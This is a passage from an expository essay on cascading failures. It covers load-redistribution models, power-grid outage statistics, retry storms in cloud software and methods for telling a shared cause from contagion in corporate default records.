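|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 61% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 14% | 80% |

Raising the average load by half increases the expected number of failures from about 1 to at least 800. At the highest load, a cascade that reaches 500 failures can't stop, because it has added 0.2 to every load and no unit had more spare capacity than that.

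In this model λ is nP divided by the range of initial loads, so doubling the number of units doubles λ. Each extra unit is one more that any failure can overload. Dobson and colleagues conclude that many unlikely interactions can be as dangerous as a few likely ones. They speculate that running a power grid over the internet might make it more fragile in this way. *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes a variant of the model in which each failure adds load only to a random sample of units. λ then depends on the size of the sample, which need not grow with the holding.

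A fixed P simplifies the mathematics but is often unrealistic. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) points out that the load a failure passes on can depend on how much the failed unit was carrying. In *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017), the working lines within a network share the extra load equally. Under this rule, a failure among 1,000 lines adds about a tenth as much load to each of the others as a failure among 100.

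When failures can spread, adding units can make a holding safer. Suppose ten machines share a load of 8 equally, and each can carry at most 1. They can survive two failures, but if three fail, the other seven would each have to carry 8/7, so they fail too. Adding two machines without adding load would let the group survive four failures. Size helps even if the load grows in proportion to the number of machines. If each machine fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of total collapse is 7% for ten machines but only 0.08% for 100.

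Correlation removes much of this advantage. In the model with good and bad years, about 40 of the 100 machines fail directly in a bad year, and the overload causes the rest to fail. The expected loss is then (5 × 4 + 100)/6 = 20, compared with about 10 if the direct failures are independent. The shared cause doubles the expected loss even though each machine's chance of failing directly is unchanged.

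Extra connections can also protect a unit. Dobson and colleagues describe a model by Watts in which a unit fails only when a large enough fraction of its neighbours have failed, so the loss of one neighbour has little effect on a unit with many healthy ones.

### Estimates from power-line records

Grid operators record the minute in which each power line goes out of service, and researchers use these times to group outages into cascades and stages. They usually count a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour, and a new stage within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. They then estimate λ by dividing the number of outages that came after the first stage of each cascade by the total number of outages.

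Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied outages from 1997 to 2006 on a grid of about 200 lines. Of 396 outages in 226 cascades, 100 came after the first stage, so λ was about 0.25. Larger records from North American utilities give similar figures. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power*, obtained 0.29 from 8,864 outages over ten years. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, obtained 0.28 from 10,942 outages over 14 years from 1999.

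These values are well below the threshold, and each initial outage leads to a total of between 1.3 and 1.4 outages. But the averages come mostly from short cascades. Dobson and Carreras found that λ rose from 0.18 in the first step to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in the next three, then levelled off at about 0.75. Their record contains 31 outages ten steps after the initial ones, whereas a constant λ of 0.29 would predict about 0.03. A constant λ can therefore match the average loss while greatly understating the risk of a long cascade.

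Part of the rise may come from the strain that earlier outages put on the remaining lines. Long cascades are also more common in bad weather. Dobson and colleagues estimated λ at 0.55 for weather-related cascades and 0.13 for the rest. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (Dobson, 2018) estimates the chance that a cascade reaches ten or more stages at 0.5% overall but 3.7% in storms. These methods rely on timing alone, so if a storm brings down two lines separately within an hour, they count the second outage as a consequence of the first.

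The records do not clearly show a higher λ in larger grids. The estimate of 0.25 came from about 200 lines and the estimate of 0.28 from 614. In *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024) compared connected groups of lines that went out within the same minute in two networks, one of 608 lines in the north-western United States and one of 1,238 lines centred on New York. In both networks, 93% of these groups contained only one line. Groups of three or more lines made up 2% in the smaller network and 1% in the larger.

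This is weak evidence, because the networks differ in weather and equipment, and each belongs to a larger grid. Failures can also spread over long distances. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) found that half of the successive stages of cascades were more than 100 miles apart along the network. Building new lines far from the old ones therefore might not isolate them from the old lines' failures.

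### Recent work on power grids

In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated the European grid at several levels of carbon emissions. Unlike the Nordic study, theirs includes lines that fail because earlier failures overload them. They started with a grid that could withstand the loss of any one line, then removed lines in pairs, running about 1.1 billion simulations per emissions level.

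In simulations by Titz and colleagues, near-total blackouts without countermeasures were about 100 times as frequent at zero emissions as in a scenario close to today's system. The risk rose because lines with the same capacity carried more power over longer distances. The grid also had less inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines that slows sudden changes in frequency. The researchers estimate that adding enough inertia to bring the risk back to its present level would cost about €1.1 billion a year.

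Estimates of cascade risk depend on which interactions the model includes. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) lets one line's failure affect another only if the effect exceeds a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff allows more paths for a cascade and typically gives a higher risk estimate.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal to many interacting factors, which led to fast rises in voltage and cascading disconnections of generators. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in both areas, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. A model that includes only overloaded lines would miss this kind of cascade.

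### Retry storms

Failures also cascade in cloud services. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) cites a study by Gunawi and colleagues of more than 3,000 problems in cloud systems, in which roughly a third of failures spread between components. Failures can spread through retries, among other ways. A program that gets no answer from another usually sends its request again, which adds work when the other program is already having trouble. If a request passes through three layers of software and each makes up to three attempts to reach the next, a database behind the last layer may receive it 27 times.

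The overload can outlast whatever started it. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this a metastable failure and describes retry storms as a common source of outages. In an example from *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients retry after waiting four steps.

A server that receives 30 requests per step and can process 35 clears a small backlog at five requests per step. But when more than 140 requests are waiting, new ones take over four steps to reach the front, and clients start sending duplicates. If every request arrives twice, the server receives 60 per step and falls further behind, even though the original disturbance is over. Some software prevents this by capping the share of traffic that can be retries.

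### Sudden transitions to mass failure

A holding can also move abruptly from a few failures to nearly total failure after a small change in conditions. *Phase Transitions in Operational Risk* (Anand and Kühn, 2018) models a bank's business processes, each of which needs support from others to keep running. A process breaks down the next day if its support, after random fluctuations, falls below zero. It can start working again once it has enough support.

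In the simplest case, all processes are alike. If a share m of them is broken down today, the share broken down tomorrow is

Φ(Jm − θ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The number θ measures a process's support when all the others work, so its chance of breaking down by itself is p = Φ(−θ). J measures how much support it loses when all the others are down.

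The table takes J = 4 and starts with every process working.

| Chance of breaking down alone, p | Share eventually broken down |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 7% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 5.2% | 99% |

The jump comes when p reaches about 5.1%, beyond which there is no stable state with most processes working. Lowering p back to 5% doesn't undo the collapse, because the broken processes now keep one another from recovering. They recover only if p falls below about 0.9%. Between 0.9% and 5.1%, the same bank could be mostly working or mostly broken, depending on its history.

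Anand and Kühn scale the interactions to keep J from rising with the number of processes, so the transition in their model doesn't depend on that number. If each new process did increase J, adding processes could eventually cause a collapse on its own. At p = 2%, the collapse would happen when J passed about 8.3.

Molins and Vives (2015), in *Model risk on credit risk*, describe a similar effect in loan portfolios, where a small rise in default correlation past a threshold can make very large losses much more likely. They suggest that the American subprime crisis and the European debt crisis may be examples. Their model takes the average default rate from data, so crossing the threshold changes the distribution of losses but not the expected loss.

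## Telling a shared cause from contagion in failure records

An owner whose units tend to fail together needs to know why before buying more, because contagion may raise the failure rate per unit as the holding grows, while a shared cause will not. Yearly failure counts from a holding of constant size often aren't enough to tell the two apart, because both can produce the same counts.

### Two models that agree at 100 units

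The model with good and bad years has a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.2. Davis and Lo's contagion model can closely match both figures for 100 units, with a direct failure probability of p = 0.005 and an infection probability of q = 0.2. Its failure rate is then 9.9%, and its correlation, from a formula given by Mori, is 0.199. On average, one unit fails directly every two years, and it typically brings down about 20 others.

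The two models disagree at every other size.

| Units | Failure rate, shared cause | Failure rate, contagion | Expected failures, shared cause | Expected failures, contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.4% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.9% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 10% | 18% | 20 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 100 | 634 |

With enough years of data, an owner of 100 units could rule out one of these models. Under contagion, 61% of years have no failures, compared with about 1% in the model with good and bad years. But a different shared cause would remove this difference. Suppose that nothing fails in 61% of years. In 30% of years a storm destroys each unit with probability 0.21, in 8% a stronger storm does so with probability 0.37, and in just over 1% the probability is a half or more. For 100 units, the yearly counts would then be distributed almost exactly as under contagion. For 1,000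 units, the storms would still destroy only 9.9% of the units on average.

Mori relates this kind of imitation to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem applies to interchangeable units in a group that could grow without limit and without changing how the existing units behave. Any dependence among such units is equivalent to their sharing a hidden chance of failure that varies. Rullière and colleagues give the state of the economy as an example of this hidden factor. Contagion violates the theorem's condition because new units endanger the existing ones, so a change in the group's size can reveal it.

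### Comparing holdings of different sizes

The simplest test is therefore to compare failure rates per unit in small and large holdings, using records from the same years and conditions. In the model with good and bad years, the rates for a holding of 100 and a holding of 1,000 typically differ by about 3 percentage points if both go through the same year, and by about 19 points if the records come from different years. A difference of 19 points could hide a good deal of contagion.

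Large and small holders may also own different kinds of units. A large company might buy better machines and employ its own repair staff, which would lower its failure rate and hide any contagion. Or it might buy everything on offer, including units that smaller buyers rejected, and its higher failure rate would then look like contagion.

Corporate default records show why a shared cause is hard to tell from contagion. In Mori's data, Moody's rated an average of 860 companies between 1950 and 1979, and 0.29% of them defaulted each year. Between 1980 and 2023 it rated an average of 4,276, and 1.68% defaulted each year. The number of companies grew fivefold and the default rate almost sixfold. Contagion might explain why the rate rose with the number of companies, but so might the increase in the share with speculative ratings, from 28% to 39%, or the many other changes in the economy.

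Contagion of constant strength would explain less than half of the increase. With the values of p and q that Mori fits to the earlier period, Davis and Lo's model gives a default rate of about 0.85% for 4,276 companies. Even this rate assumes that contagion caused all of the clustering in the earlier period.

### Timing and common factors

Another approach is to look at the period just after a failure. Under contagion, other units' risk of failure rises and then gradually returns to normal. A Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, can estimate the size and duration of this rise.

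A shared cause can produce the same pattern as contagion, with one failure tending to be followed by others. In the model with good and bad years, a failure in January is evidence of a bad year, so more failures than usual tend to follow even though none causes another. The power-line studies faced this problem when one storm brought down several lines within an hour. Contagion can also be too slow for a short observation window to capture.

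Analysts therefore try to control for common factors. They estimate each unit's chance of failing from the weather, the economy or the unit's own condition, then check whether failures cluster more than these estimates imply. If they leave out an important factor, its effect looks like contagion.

Controlling for too much causes the opposite error, which is missing real contagion. Suppose a broken cooling fan in one machine heats the machine beside it until that one fails too. An analyst who controls for temperature will attribute the second failure to heat and find no contagion, although the first failure caused the heat.

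Analysts cannot observe some factors but can infer them from the failures. If more units fail than the observed factors imply, the estimate of the hidden factor goes up. A model with a flexible enough hidden factor can therefore also attribute failures caused by contagion to that factor.

### Cutting or adding links

An owner who can isolate units has a better test. Suppose there are many groups of 100 units exposed to the same conditions, and the owner randomly chooses half of the groups and divides each into isolated blocks of ten. In the contagion example, the failure rate in the divided groups falls from 9.9% to 1.4%. With a shared cause, the rate is the same in the divided and undivided groups. Adding links between units would also work, but under contagion it would cause extra failures.

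The random choice matters because owners usually isolate the units they are most worried about, which may have a high failure rate even after isolation. Even with random choice, isolation can also block a shared cause. A computer disconnected from the internet is safe from infection by other computers, and it would also have missed CrowdStrike's faulty update. If isolated units can no longer help one another, their failure rate may rise, which would hide some of the benefit of stopping contagion. The test can also take years, since an undivided group of 100 in the example has no failures in most years.

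### The dispute over corporate defaults

Researchers can't cut the links between companies at random, so studies of corporate defaults have relied mostly on timing and common factors. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) studied 2,770 American industrial firms, with 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. It used estimates of each firm's default risk based on four figures: the firm's recent stock return, its "distance to default" (roughly, how far its assets exceed its debts, allowing for how much the assets fluctuate), a short-term interest rate and the stock market's return.

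They then divided the 26 years into periods of unequal length, so that the estimates implied the same number of defaults in each. If the four figures explained all the clustering, the number of actual defaults in each period would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With eight expected defaults per period, the variance should have been about 8, but it was 14.9. The result was similar for every expected number of defaults they tried.

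Das and colleagues estimated that a correlation of 1% to 4% remained after they accounted for the four figures. As a rough comparison, they cite a study that found 14% to 20% without removing the effect of common factors. Observable factors therefore seemed to explain most of the clustering. The remaining correlation could have come from contagion, a hidden factor or an observable factor that the estimates left out. Adding growth in industrial production did not remove it.

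Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, repeated the test on nearly the same defaults with different explanatory figures and found no significant excess clustering. Nielsen (2011), in *Essays on Correlation Modelling*, gives a longer version of the study, which covers 2,557 firms and 370 defaults. Lando and Nielsen replaced the short-term interest rate with the gap between long-term and short-term rates, and added industrial production and three figures from each firm's balance sheet. With the original four figures, 30 of their 54 tests showed a significant departure from the Poisson pattern. With the new list, only one did, which is fewer than chance would produce on average.

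This makes omitted factors a plausible explanation for the original result, but it doesn't rule out contagion. The researchers chose their figures using the same defaults on which they ran the tests, which makes a good fit more likely. They also simulated 2,000 firms rated A or B, where B-rated firms were ten times as likely to default and each default by a B-rated firm immediately pushed 1% of the A-rated firms down to B. None of the tests detected this contagion, because they took each firm's current rating as given.

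The two researchers therefore looked for contagion in other ways. Using a Hawkes process, they found no significant direct effect of one default on other firms' default rates. Downgrades became more common after a default, and this effect faded to about an eighth of its initial size within a year. But Nielsen notes that this may be because rating agencies examined firms more closely after a default. Defaults also had some effect on other firms' distance to default.

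The written histories almost never attributed a default to a company outside the defaulter's corporate family. A well-known case within one family, from before the study period, is the Penn Central railway, which went bankrupt in June 1970 and stopped paying fees to the Lehigh Valley Railroad. Lehigh Valley still had to pay its own fees to Penn Central, and went bankrupt three days later. Penn Central was Lehigh Valley's majority shareholder, so Nielsen's rules would have excluded the second default. Excluding it makes sense in a study of whether defaults spread between separate companies, but an investor who owned bonds in both railways would have lost money on both.

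In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) looked for a hidden common factor, which statisticians call frailty, in the records of 2,793 firms over the same years as Das and colleagues. The hidden factor changed slowly over time, and its rise from lowest to highest point at least doubled the average default rate. Of the 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted in the next five years. The model gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least that many defaults with the hidden factor, and a negligible chance without it.

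A hidden factor can be hard to separate from contagion. Duffie and colleagues point out that the defaults of Enron and WorldCom may have revealed accounting problems that other firms shared. If so, the defaults were a sign of existing danger. But if frightened lenders then refused credit to healthy firms, the defaults created a new danger. Schwenkler, discussing *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, notes that researchers first treated frailty as a statistical residual but have more recently interpreted it as capturing this second process.

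In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) allowed for contagion as well as observable and hidden common factors. They rejected common factors alone as an explanation and found strong evidence of contagion. Once they included contagion, no significant clustering remained unexplained. Nielsen had criticised an earlier paper by two of them for counting 24 simultaneous railway defaults, 22 of them by firms that belonged to Penn Central. That criticism may not apply to the later study, but it shows how much a single event can affect the results.

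Corporate defaults bunch on the 1st and 15th of the month, when many bonds have interest payments due, and this explains some of the clustering in daily data. In *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, Kramer and Löffler modelled such patterns and estimated each firm's risk using only earlier data, as a bank would have had to do at the time. Their results support independence once the estimates include these refinements.

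More recently, Mori used 104 years of defaults to test whether contagion improves a model in which the default probability already varies from year to year. It clearly did for all rated companies together and for speculative-grade companies, but not for investment-grade ones. For all companies, adding contagion raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, by 17.5. Allowing a more flexible pattern of good and bad years instead raised it by only 1.1, despite using more parameters. Even so, changes in the default probability accounted for about six times as much of the variance as contagion did.

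Some of this improvement may come from the growth in the number of rated companies. The contagion model gives a higher default rate when there are more companies, whereas the alternatives assume the same range of conditions throughout. If riskier firms began issuing bonds as the market grew, the model would wrongly count part of the effect of that change as contagion.

On balance, the evidence suggests that there is some contagion between companies, but that common factors cause most of the clustering. This gives a bond investor no reason to expect a higher default rate in a larger portfolio, because the companies can harm one another whether or not the investor owns their bonds. A bank that finances the creation of new companies may have such a reason, because its lending adds to the number that can fail and harm others.

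### How much a record reveals about the mean

Correlation also makes the failure rate p harder to estimate. One year of failure records for n units with correlation ρ provides only as much information about p as records for n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent units. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. It has the same formula as Moody's diversity score, so for 100 units at ρ = 0.2 it is 4.8.

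The table gives the effective sample size for longer records, assuming years are independent of each other. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated failure rate and the true rate of 10%.

| Record | Observations (units × years) | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 1 year | 100 | 4.8 | 13.7 points |
| 100 units for 10 years | 1,000 | 48 | 4.3 points |
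| 10,000 units for 10 years | 100,000 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 100 units for 100 years | 10,000 | 481 | 1.4 points |

Recording a hundred times as many units hardly improves the estimate, while recording ten times as many years cuts the error by two thirds. Recording units elsewhere can also help if the same shared cause doesn't affect them.

A short record often contains no bad year and so understates the expected loss. An owner who ignores correlation will also be too confident in that low estimate. In the model with good and bad years, even a ten-year record has a 16% chance of containing no bad year. The owner of 100 units would then see about four failures a year, or 40 in 1,000 observations. A standard 95% confidence interval that assumes independence would run from 2.8% to 5.2%, far below the true rate.

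The problem is worse if bad years come in runs. Duffie and colleagues found that defaults were persistently higher than observable factors implied from 1986 to 1991 and persistently lower in the mid-1990s. Ten consecutive years may therefore contain much less information than ten independent ones.

Comparing failure rates before and after an expansion can mislead an owner who is testing for contagion, because people are more likely to expand after several years with few failures. If the observed rate was 4% before the purchase and 10% afterwards, the new units may appear to have made the old ones less safe, even if the true rate was 10% all along. Comparing the holding with similar ones that did not grow during the same years would help to reveal the mistake.
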